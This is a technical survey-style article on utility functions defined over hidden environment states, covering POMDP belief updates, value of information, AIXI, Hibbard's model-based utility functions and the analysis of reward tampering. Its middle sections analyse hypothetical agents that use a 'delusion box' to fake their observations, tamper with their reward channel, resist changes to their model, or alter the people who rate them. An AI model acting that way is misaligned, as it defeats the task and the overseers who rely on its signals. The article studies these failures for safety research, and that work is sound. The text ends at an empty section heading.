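# Utility functions over hidden features of the environment

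## How an agent can act on what it cannot see

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent with that function prefers outcomes with higher numbers. In much of the theory of artificial agents, the number depends only on what the agent observes, such as a score on a screen or a reward signal on an input channel. Many ordinary preferences depend on things the agent does not observe. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice cares whether that person lives, but she may never find out. Another example in the paper is Clippy, a stock character in this literature, who wants as many paperclips as possible but does not perceive all the paperclips in the universe.

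A utility function over hidden features of the environment is one whose value depends on facts the agent cannot observe directly. Its theory draws on statistical decision theory, the control of systems with imperfect sensors, and mathematical models of ideal learning agents. In theory, the problem of choosing well when the utility cannot be observed was solved long ago. Most of the difficulties are elsewhere, in places a newcomer would not think to look.

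### Histories, policies and hidden states

In the usual setting, the agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation from the environment, as an operator in a pumping station turns a wheel and then reads a gauge. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and it is the only information the agent has for choosing its next action. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after every history. The operator's policy can include opening the wheel a quarter turn whenever the last two readings fell, but it can't include opening the wheel whenever the pipe is blocked unless the blockage shows up in the readings.

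The blockage is part of the hidden state, which consists of everything about the environment that the observations do not directly show, including fixed parameters the agent has not been told. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of an online shop that must choose its actions based on the items in a customer's cart, without observing the customer's age or gender.

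The standard model of such a situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) define a POMDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, a set of observations, and a probability for each observation given the action and the resulting state. Their running example is a robot in an office building. The robot has a map, but its location is always somewhat uncertain because its wheels slip and its sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction.

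What the robot can have is a belief, a probability for every state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four cells in which the third cell is the goal and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a wall leaves the robot where it was. The robot starts in one of the three plain cells, each with probability one third. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It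 moves east again, still does not see the goal, and its belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Not seeing the goal after either move is enough for the robot to conclude that it has probably been pushing against the east wall.

The correct belief contains all the information in the agent's history about the present state, so a policy can choose actions from the belief alone. The single most probable state is not always enough, because it leaves out how unsure the agent is. A lost robot, for example, may do best to stop and read a sign, but it can only work this out if it takes its uncertainty into account.

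The agent also needs a way to add up rewards over time. Usually, a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum when the run has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending after each step, so one can interpret discounting as uncertainty about how long the run will last.

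### Two things a utility function can be about

Suppose a closed box holds paperclips, and a counter on its lid shows a number. One agent has the number on the counter as its utility. That is an observation-based utility: anyone could compute it from the history alone. Another agent has the number of paperclips in the box as its utility, which is a hidden-state utility, since it takes the hidden state as an argument. As long as the counter is accurate, the two agents behave in the same way. If the counter has a dial that the agent can turn by hand, the first agent gains by turning it and the second gains nothing. (Ring and Orseau pushed this to its limit with the "delusion box", a device with which an agent can rewrite its own observations, as Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recounts.)

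The reward in a POMDP is a function of the hidden state, so POMDPs already include a form of utility over hidden features. In classical reinforcement learning, the agent learns what to do from the reward it perceives at every step, but planning in a known POMDP does not require perceiving the reward. The belief update above uses only observations, and an agent whose model includes the reward function can compute expected rewards without ever confirming which state it is in.

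### The rule for an unknown parameter

Statisticians studied this problem before computer scientists did. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considers a buyer who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured units, an unknown proportion $p$ of which is defective. The buyer prefers to accept the lot when $p$ is below some threshold $p_0$ and to reject it otherwise. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so the buyer draws a sample. Wald defines a loss that depends on the decision and the true distribution. In one version, accepting a lot with $p > p_0$ loses an amount proportional to $p - p_0$, and rejecting a lot with $p < p_0$ loses an amount proportional to $p_0 - p$. The loss is a function of the hidden parameter $p$, but the buyer never has to learn its value.

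Wald judges a procedure by its risk, which is the expected loss plus the expected cost of the experiments. The risk still depends on the unknown truth, and a procedure that does well for one value of $p$ may do badly for another. One way to settle the matter is to weight the possible truths by a prior probability and minimise the average risk, which gives what statisticians call a Bayes solution. (Another is to minimise the worst case.) With utility in place of loss, and $\theta$ for the unknown parameter, the Bayes solution comes down to this: after evidence $e$, choose

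$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid e)\, U(\theta, a),$$

the action with the highest expected utility given the evidence.

L. J. Savage defended that rule by arguing that anyone whose preferences obey certain postulates of rationality must choose as if maximising subjective expected utility. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, disputes the argument. People often violate the postulates, but Savage's defenders consider this irrelevant because the theory concerns how one ought to choose. Shafer replies that the argument itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. Most work on hidden-state utility does not address this dispute and stipulates an agent with a prior and a utility function. That seems reasonable for a theory of what such an agent would do, although any problem with the stipulation is also a problem for the theory.

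### A valve that nobody opens

For example, a valve inside a sealed housing points left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. The agent must start either the left pump or the right pump. Its utility is 1 if the pump matches the valve and 0 if not, but the agent never sees whether they match.

If the agent acts at once, it should start the left pump, for an expected utility of 0.6. It could first run a test that reports the valve's position correctly 90% of the time, whichever way the valve points, but lowers its utility by 0.1. The test reads "left" with probability $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, and the valve then points left with probability $0.54/0.58 \approx 0.931$. It reads "right" with probability 0.42, and the valve then points right with probability $0.36/0.42 \approx 0.857$. Either way, the agent should start the pump that the test indicates. It will be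 correct with probability $0.54 + 0.36 = 0.9$, for an expected utility of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so it should test first.

The test raises the chance of a match from 0.6 to 0.9, so it is worth 0.3 to this agent, which should run the test if doing so lowers its utility by less than that. Decision theorists call this amount the value of information. A test has value only if its result could change what the agent does. If the valve had pointed left with probability 0.95, left would still be more likely than right after a "right" reading (0.095 against 0.045 before normalising), so the test would be worth nothing.

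A second test, with errors independent of the first, is not worthwhile here because each test reduces expected utility by 0.1. After "left", the agent is correct with probability 0.931, so further testing can add at most 0.069. After "right", one more test would raise the probability of a match from 0.857 to 0.9, a gain of only 0.043. Two more tests would subtract 0.2, which is more than the 0.143 the agent could gain even by becoming certain.

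An agent in a POMDP needs no separate mechanism for gathering information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the framework does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since nearly every action does some of each. An agent that maximises expected utility over whole policies will test exactly when testing raises its expected utility.

### The averaging identity

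The valve agent never receives its utility, yet the calculation went through without trouble. The reason is general. Let $h$ be a complete history and $\theta$ the hidden state, which may be a fixed parameter or an entire sequence of changing states. The probability that policy $\pi$ leads to $h$ while $\theta$ is true splits into two factors:

$$P^\pi(h, \theta) = \pi(h)\,\nu(h, \theta).$$

Here $\pi(h)$ is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in $h$. The other factor, $\nu(h,\theta)$, collects everything the world contributes: the prior probability of $\theta$, with the chance of each change of state if there are any, and the chance of each observation given $\theta$ and the actions so far. The hidden state does not appear in $\pi(h)$, because a policy has access to the history and to nothing else. When one computes the probability of $\theta$ given $h$,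 the factor $\pi(h)$ therefore cancels:

$$P(\theta \mid h) = \frac{\pi(h)\,\nu(h,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi(h)\,\nu(h,\theta')} = \frac{\nu(h,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \nu(h,\theta')}.$$

What the history reveals about the hidden state is the same whatever policy produced that history. Now define the averaged utility as the expected hidden-state utility given the history, $\bar U(h) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, U(h,\theta)$. Then for every policy

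$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U] = \sum_h \sum_\theta P^\pi(h,\theta)\, U(h,\theta) = \sum_h P^\pi(h) \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, U(h,\theta) = \mathbb{E}^\pi[\bar U].$$

Averaged utility is a function of the history alone. Replacing the hidden-state utility with it does not change the expected utility of any policy, so the ranking of policies also stays the same. Kosoy states the same identity for rewards that arrive step by step, with or without discounting, in POMDPs where the agent does not know the transition probabilities or the reward function.

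For the valve, the averaged utility is a short table, with the cost of the test already taken off:

| History | Averaged utility |
|---|---|
| start left pump at once | 0.600 |
| start right pump at once | 0.400 |
| test reads "left", start left pump | 0.831 |
| test reads "left", start right pump | −0.031 |
| test reads "right", start right pump | 0.757 |
| test reads "right", start left pump | 0.043 |

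An agent that had only this table and the chances of the two readings (0.58 and 0.42) would test first and follow the reading, even if it did not know that there was a valve. Its expected utility would be $0.58 \times 0.831 + 0.42 \times 0.757 = 0.8$.

Since the agent now gets its utility from its own state of belief, it might seem to have a reason to arrange to believe pleasant things. Kaelbling and colleagues raise this worry about their own version, in which the reward of a belief is $\sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$ and the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities are the true ones and the expected reward is the true expected reward. Suppose, in the valve example, that the agent can glue the needle of the test so that it always reads "left", and that its model includes the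 glue. A reading of "left" is then certain whichever way the valve points, so the probability stays at 0.6 and the agent has lost 0.1 for nothing. This depends on the model being right about the glue, which isn't guaranteed if the agent learns its model from experience.

Averaging turns any reward on hidden states into a reward on beliefs, but some rewards on beliefs are not the average of any hidden-state reward. One example is a bonus for being certain of the state, whatever it is. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) therefore notes that some decision processes defined over beliefs do not yield optimal policies for any POMDP.

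A Bayesian agent that cares about what it cannot see chooses actions by their expected utility given its history, like any other Bayesian agent. It looks into the box when looking has higher expected utility than not looking.

### AIXI

The valve problem came with a list of possible hidden states and their probabilities. AIXI, an idealised agent due to Marcus Hutter, does without such a list by considering every computable environment at once. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give its rule in one line. At time $t$ the agent takes the action

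$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \bigl[r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,T(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m}) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is an environment program, which turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards and is one hypothesis about the world. $T$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum admits only programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_{t+m}$, output exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ that have already occurred, followed by the future ones under consideration. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. A program that gets even one past observation wrong drops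 out of the sum, and the agent needs no other updating.

The bracket is the total reward from now until $m$ steps ahead. The alternating operations in front of it represent planning, in which the agent takes the best action, sums over every observation and reward that might follow, takes the best next action in each case, and so on to the end. The $\arg\max$ at the front gives the first action of the best plan.

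AIXI explores for the same reason that the valve agent tests. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's weighting of environments. No computer can carry out AIXI's rule exactly. Even with a tractable model in place of all programs, the number of sequences a naive planner must consider grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and four possible percepts (an observation together with its reward) at each step, planning ten steps ahead means considering about a billion sequences.

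AIXI learns to predict its observations and rewards. Veness and colleagues prove that the expected sum of its squared prediction errors over all time, under the true environment $\mu$, is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $K(\mu)$ is roughly the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. But experience cannot distinguish between programs that give the same outputs in response to every possible sequence of actions. If one such program simulates a full box of paperclips and another simulates an empty one, their relative weight depends only on their lengths, whatever the agent experiences.

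The agent receives the reward in the formula as part of its input, so this form of AIXI has an observation-based utility. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions, defined over whole histories. By the averaging identity, this class includes the averaged form of many hidden-state utilities, but someone still has to specify the hidden-state utility and compute the average.

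### What the identity leaves open

The identity takes $U$ as given, which is a strong assumption for a rich environment, where the utility is hard to write down. In the valve example, $U(\theta, a)$ could refer to the valve's two positions by name. But an agent that learns its own model of the world may end up with a model in which nothing is labeled "paperclip", and an environment program is just a string of instructions.

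Evidence cannot always settle what the utility is. If the valve agent has no test, and nothing else it can observe depends on the valve, the identity still holds. The agent will start the left pump every time, with an expected utility of 0.6. This is optimal, but the agent will never learn anything about the valve. The proposals differ on whether this is a defect in the agent or in the utility function.

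And what does learning cost? The usual measure is regret, the utility lost compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Bayesian regret averages this over the prior:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Bigl[\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}[U \mid \theta] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid \theta]\Bigr].$$

An agent that knew the valve's position would get 1, so acting at once has a regret of 0.4 and testing first has a regret of 0.2. Kosoy shows that averaging preserves expected utility but not regret, so the averaging identity does not help here. If the agent must choose a pump a hundred times while the valve stays in the same position, testing once at the start leaves an expected regret of 10.1. Testing three times and acting on the more common reading reduces it to 3.1, even though a second test was not worth taking in the single round.

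## Hibbard's model-based utility functions

An agent whose utility is the number on a counter gains by turning the counter's dial. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), considered an agent that can alter everything it observes in a similar way, using a "delusion box" that sits between the environment and its sensors. At every step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the environment and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the environment sends back, and the agent receives the output in place of the original observation. The initial program passes everything through unchanged. According to Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had earlier made a similar argument that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

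### Four agents and a box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents, all of them built like AIXI but with different utility functions. The reinforcement-learning agent has as its utility the reward in its latest observation, a number between 0 and 1. It can program the box to replace that number with 1 and leave the rest of the observation alone. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because the reward is 1 if the box exists and cannot fall below 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

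$$P > 1 - P(1-\bar r), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$ the threshold is 2/3, and with $\bar r = 0.9$ it is about 0.91. The agent may start using the box well before that, because the calculation assumes the worst about using it and the best about not using it.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If three faked observations are enough to show success and actually reaching the goal takes ten steps, this agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to produce predictable observations. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers would expect, because its utility rises as its observations rule out more environment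 programs, and the output of a program it wrote itself rules out very few.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In the special case they analyse, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box already has the maximum reward and only has to keep its code intact, so it acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival.

They present all this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard agrees that the arguments aren't complete proofs. The inequality itself is hard to fault, but it assumes that the agent has explored enough to become confident that the box exists.

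Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Hibbard finds its utility function too specialised, since designers usually want an agent to do something other than learn. He therefore looks for a way to keep agents with other goals from deluding themselves.

### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard begins with an example about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, and he judges this from his mental model of the house rather than from what he observes at the moment. Watching a film on television changes what he observes but not what he believes about the dogs. He proposes computing an agent's utility in the same way, in two steps.

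In the first step, the agent infers a model of the environment from its history $h$. The model is a single environment program, which may make random choices, and the agent picks the most probable one:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad \rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}.$$

Here $|q|$ is the length of the program in bits, and $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ produces the observations in $h$ given the actions in $h$. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent does, gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$.

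In the second step, the agent computes utility from the internal states of that program. Because the program makes random choices, it could have gone through several different sequences of internal states $z$ while producing the same observations. The agent averages over them:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P\bigl(z \mid h, \lambda(h)\bigr)\; u_{\lambda(h)}(h, z).$$

This is the averaged utility of the previous section, computed within a single model. Although it is a function of the history alone, Ring and Orseau's arguments do not apply to it, because the utility functions in those arguments depend only on observations, while the history also contains the agent's actions. If the agent has just told the box to show paperclips, seeing paperclips does not change the probability that they exist. Hibbard points out that a utility function with no access to actions could not take into account that the agent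 had blinded itself.

When Hibbard published the proposal, he knew of no algorithm that finds the most probable program. He then proved in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that a finite search is enough if the programs use finite memory. Some program, $n$ bits long, lists the observations in the history. It explains them with probability 1, so its score is its prior probability, which in this version is $4^{-n}$. Any longer program has a lower prior and therefore a lower score, even if it also explains the history perfectly, so the agent only has to check programs of up to $n$ bits. But $n$ grows with the history, and the number of programs of a given length doubles with each extra bit, so the proof doesn't yield a practical method.

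### Writing a utility function before there is a model

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, the function can refer to the model directly. If the designer knows nothing about it, Hibbard thinks no model-based utility function is possible. The physical world is between these cases, and for it he proposes a specification, a description that the agent will match to some structure in the model it learns. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification could include his name and address, photographs and recordings of him, and anything else that helps identify him.

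Hibbard assumes that algorithms exist for matching specifications to models, but does not say how they would work. This leaves a large part of the problem open, as the examples below show.

The agent also needs time to learn the model. Until some time step $M$, it follows a training utility function that makes it explore, then switches to its "mature" utility function, which is computed from the model. The designer can choose $M$ in advance, or the agent can switch once its model predicts well enough. Hibbard adds that in many real settings the agent should keep learning, perhaps by alternating between the two functions.

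### Three hidden variables

His main example has an environment with three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each of which is 0 or 1. They change at every step:

$$s_t = \begin{cases} r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.99,\\ \text{the opposite value} & \text{with probability } 0.01,\end{cases} \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. So $r$ repeats $s$ one step late, and $v$ repeats it two steps late. Without the noise, the variables usually go round a cycle of seven steps:

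| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ (observed) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $r$ (not observed) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $v$ (observed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(If all three variables are 0, they stay at 0 until the noise intervenes.)

The agent observes $s$ and $v$ through two sensor readings, $o$ and $p$. Its action sets four switches, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Switch $b$ is the delusion box. When it is on, the readings show the positions of $c$ and $d$ instead of $s$ and $v$. Switch $a$ is the agent's guess. The utility is 1 when $a$ equals "the environment variable that is not observed" in the two readings, and 0 otherwise. None of the switches affects $s$, $r$ or $v$.

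The agent can infer that $r$ exists. Two binary readings have only four combinations, too few to keep track of a cycle of seven, so the environment must contain at least one more variable. Also, when the agent turns $b$ on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually continues as if nothing had happened, so the memory of the cycle can't be in the readings. Hibbard wrote a short program that tries all 1,458 combinations of starting value and rules in which one variable comes from a two-input operation and the other two are copies. Only the true rules reproduce the cycle, apart from a version that swaps the inputs of the "exclusive or". He claims only that the agent is very likely to learn the right model, because in a finite history the noise might coincide with some other variable, such as the agent's own guesses.

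Once the agent has the model, the specification matches $r$, and the mature agent tries to guess $r$. If it keeps $b$ off, $r_t$ equals $s_{t-1}$ at each step. The agent has just seen $s_{t-1}$, so it always guesses correctly and its utility is 1 per step. Hibbard (2015) gives a utility of 0.99 in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, but his equations give 1, because the noise enters $s$ before the agent observes it.

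Suppose the agent turns $b$ on at step $t$. It does not see $s_t$, which it needs to guess $r_{t+1}$. It can still compute $r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1}$ from what it saw earlier, and this equals $s_t$ with probability 0.99. Its expected utility at the next step is therefore 0.99 instead of 1. If it turns $b$ off at step $t+1$, it sees $s$ again and its expected utility returns to 1.

If it leaves $b$ on, it has to infer each value of $s$ from earlier values that it also inferred, so the noise accumulates. A guess that depends on $n$ independent chances of a flip is correct when an even number of flips occur, which has probability $(1 + 0.98^n)/2$. For the first five unseen steps, $n$ is 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and in the long run it grows by four every seven steps.

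| Consecutive steps unseen | Expected utility of the next guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.971 |
| 5 | 0.961 |
| 100 | 0.658 |

Eventually the agent does no better than a coin flip, with an expected utility of 0.5. Nothing offsets this loss, since the agent's utility does not depend on the readings, so it keeps $b$ off. This is Hibbard's Proposition 3, and it is correct given the model and the matched specification.

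However, one blind step loses the agent only a hundredth of one step's utility, so the agent would turn $b$ on if doing so had an unrelated benefit worth 0.02.

### When the variable is also a sensor reading

Hibbard gives a shorter example in which the agent does observe the variable it cares about. The variable $s$ keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent observes $s$ through a single reading $o$, which it can again overwrite, and its utility is 1 when it has correctly predicted the next value of $s$. It is certain on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so its average utility is $0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875$. If it keeps overwriting $o$, it has to guess at every step, and the average falls to 0.5.

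The specification in this example is "the environment variable that is observed", and Hibbard matches it to $s$. But the learned model also contains the reading $o$. If the specification matched $o$ instead, the agent could turn the box on, set the reading to whatever it had predicted, and get a utility of 1 at every step, which is higher than 0.875. It would then delude itself, as Ring and Orseau's agents do, even though its utility is still a function of variables in a model. Computing utility from a model prevents self-delusion only if the specification refers to the thing in the world and not the sensor's report of it.

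### How far the argument reaches

Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates his claim by examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents. He argues more generally that these agents have to keep observing because they need accurate estimates of the variables in their model to maximise utility. That holds in his examples because the agent gets utility from matching a variable. If the utility in the three-variable environment were instead the value of $r$, whatever the agent guessed, the agent would have no reason to keep $b$ off. No switch affects $r$, so its expected utility would be the same whether it was blind or not.

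As with the glued needle in the previous section, an agent whose model is correct has no motive to use the box for what it shows. Whether it has a motive to avoid the box depends on how much it values the information it would lose.

In a deterministic world, that information may be worth nothing. If the noise in the three-variable example were zero, an agent that had learned the model and seen the variables could predict $r$ forever, and blinding itself would make no difference. Hibbard acknowledges this and replies, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, that our universe is fundamentally stochastic. This is a fair reply, but if the noise is small, the motive to keep observing may be small too. An agent that stops observing because its model predicts everything also takes a risk, since it will not find out if the model is wrong.

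In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) responds to the worry about wrong models with the example of a pistol on a table. Someone who mistakes the pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. Similarly, an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than by deluding itself. This argument is convincing for gross errors, but less so when a generally good model omits the effect of switch $b$, because the agent would then mistake its own switch settings for evidence about the world.

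Relying on a single best model can also lower an agent's expected utility by making it ignore uncertainty. The valve from the previous section points left with probability 0.6. If "left" and "right" are two separate models, an agent that keeps only the more probable one treats "left" as certain. It sees no value in testing, so it starts the left pump at once and gets an expected utility of 0.6, whereas an agent that kept both models would test first and get 0.8. A single program that sets the valve at random would avoid the problem, but one program may not always be able to represent all the agent's uncertainty. Keeping every program, as AIXI does, also avoids the problem but requires defining the utility for all of them.

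The specification may also fail. Hibbard notes that the learned model might contain no unobserved variable, or several. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching, and Hibbard gives no rule for choosing among several matches. Even a unique match can be wrong. Replacing $r$ in the model with its opposite, and adjusting the other rules to compensate, gives a new model that makes exactly the same predictions and also has one unobserved variable. An agent that matched this variable would guess $r$ wrongly every time, and no observation could correct it. Hibbard's agent avoids this mistake only because the extra negations make the program longer.

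### Changing the utility function or the people behind it

Hibbard proves that an agent that won't delude itself also won't rewrite its utility function into one that favours delusion, given three assumptions: the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges every possible successor by its current utility function, and it already chooses the best continuation by that standard, so no successor can be strictly better. The proof applies to any utility function, model-based or not.

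Hibbard's book also discusses a difficulty with model-based utility functions. As the agent learns, it should update its model and the utility function computed from it. The designer builds in these updates, but an agent that maximises its current utility function may calculate that it would do better by removing them. Its utility function would then never become more accurate.

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, distinguishes self-delusion from another problem, in which the agent corrupts the source of its reward. If utility depends on how highly people value their situation, the agent could raise it by changing the people, and an accurate model would show that they really were more satisfied. Hibbard proposes assigning a value of 0 to actions that raise people's ratings by altering the people. He doubts that anyone could prove this works, and suggests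 estimating the probability that it does.

### The analysis with causal diagrams

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that Hibbard solved the delusion box problem only in specific cases, and they try to state the conditions more generally. They draw the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are the agent's actions, the rewards, and other relevant variables. An arrow from one node to another means the first may affect the second. The agent can have an incentive to influence a variable for the sake of reward only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward, though such a path does not guarantee that the incentive exists.

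In their example, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid and should bring only diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal. In the diagram, a path runs from the action to the way the state produces observations, then to the observation and the reward, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent may have a reason to tamper with its observations.

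One solution is a reward function that depends on the whole history, including the actions, and gives reward only to a policy that does the task. Such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. In the grid, it would reward the agent for stepping up, stepping right and stopping. Everitt and colleagues concede that this is hardly useful, because it would usually be easier to program the policy directly.

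Their other solution is Hibbard's idea, which they call belief-based reward. The reward function takes the agent's belief state as input, and observations matter only because they keep the beliefs tied to the world. This creates a new problem when the agent's predictive model changes. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the environment had changed. This is much like the reversed $r$ above, except that the reversal happens during the agent's lifetime.

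An agent that takes into account when planning that it will later act on a changed model may have a reason to stop the model from changing, but it has no reason to influence the model if it plans as though it would always act on its present one. Everitt and colleagues derive both results assuming that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Hibbard's proof about self-modification needs a similar assumption, which Ring and Orseau dropped when they let the environment rewrite the agent's code.

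These results are about tampering with the model. In the full diagram, a path still runs from the action through the observation and the belief to the reward, so the diagram alone does not rule out tampering with observations. To rule it out, Everitt and colleagues need two further assumptions. First, the reward function must interpret the belief states correctly. Otherwise, the agent could gain reward from beliefs that the function misinterprets. Second, the observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has made progress on the task, because learning to predict observations does not require a model to represent anything that no future observation could reveal.

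Hibbard's unobserved variable passes this last test easily. The agent never sees $r$ directly, but $r$ is a copy of the $s$ that the agent saw one step before, and $r$ appears as $v$ one step later. Paperclips in a box that never opens and has no effect on anything outside it would not affect the agent's observations, so a model learned from those observations might not contain the paperclips at all.

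## AIXI with utility over environment programs

Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable environment program and computes utility from that program's internal states. In 2012, Alex Mennen proposed a variant of AIXI that keeps every program and assigns a utility to each. He rearranges AIXI's formula so that the reward appears inside the sum over programs, then replaces the reward with this utility.

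### From a reward to a function of programs

Suppose the agent lives for $m$ steps. Let $x_i$ be its percept at step $i$, and let $h$ be the history before step $t$. AIXI's rule weights the total reward of each possible future by the probability $\xi$ of its percepts, given the history and the planned actions. In terms of programs, this probability is

$$\xi(x_{t:m} \mid h, a_{t:m}) = \frac{\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m}) = x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{<t}) = x_{<t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}}.$$

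$q(a_{1:m})$ is the sequence of percepts that program $q$ outputs when it receives the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The denominator is the total weight of the programs that fit the history so far. It doesn't depend on the agent's planned actions, so dropping it doesn't change which action the agent chooses.

The total reward does not depend on $q$, so Mennen can move it inside the remaining sum, where it multiplies the weight of each program separately. He then puts a utility $U(q, a_{1:m})$ in its place:

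$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \; \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m}) = x_{1:m}} U(q, a_{1:m})\, 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

A program and the actions it receives determine everything that happens while it runs, including events the agent never observes. In Mennen's example, the utility could depend on whether the machine prints zeros on a part of its tape that the agent can't see.

In the example of the paperclip box with a dial on its counter, if the utility is the number of paperclips in the simulated box, Mennen's agent needs no penalty for turning the dial, as long as turning it doesn't produce a paperclip in any program that fits the history.

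Mennen assumes that $U$ is bounded. No valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1 and a bounded utility has a finite expected value. Without a bound, a program of length $n$ may simulate far more than $2^n$ paperclips, so the terms of the sum need not shrink as the programs get longer. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that, under some further assumptions, no policy has a well-defined expected utility if the agent's hypotheses include every computable function and its utility function is unbounded.

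### Postponing a payoff forever

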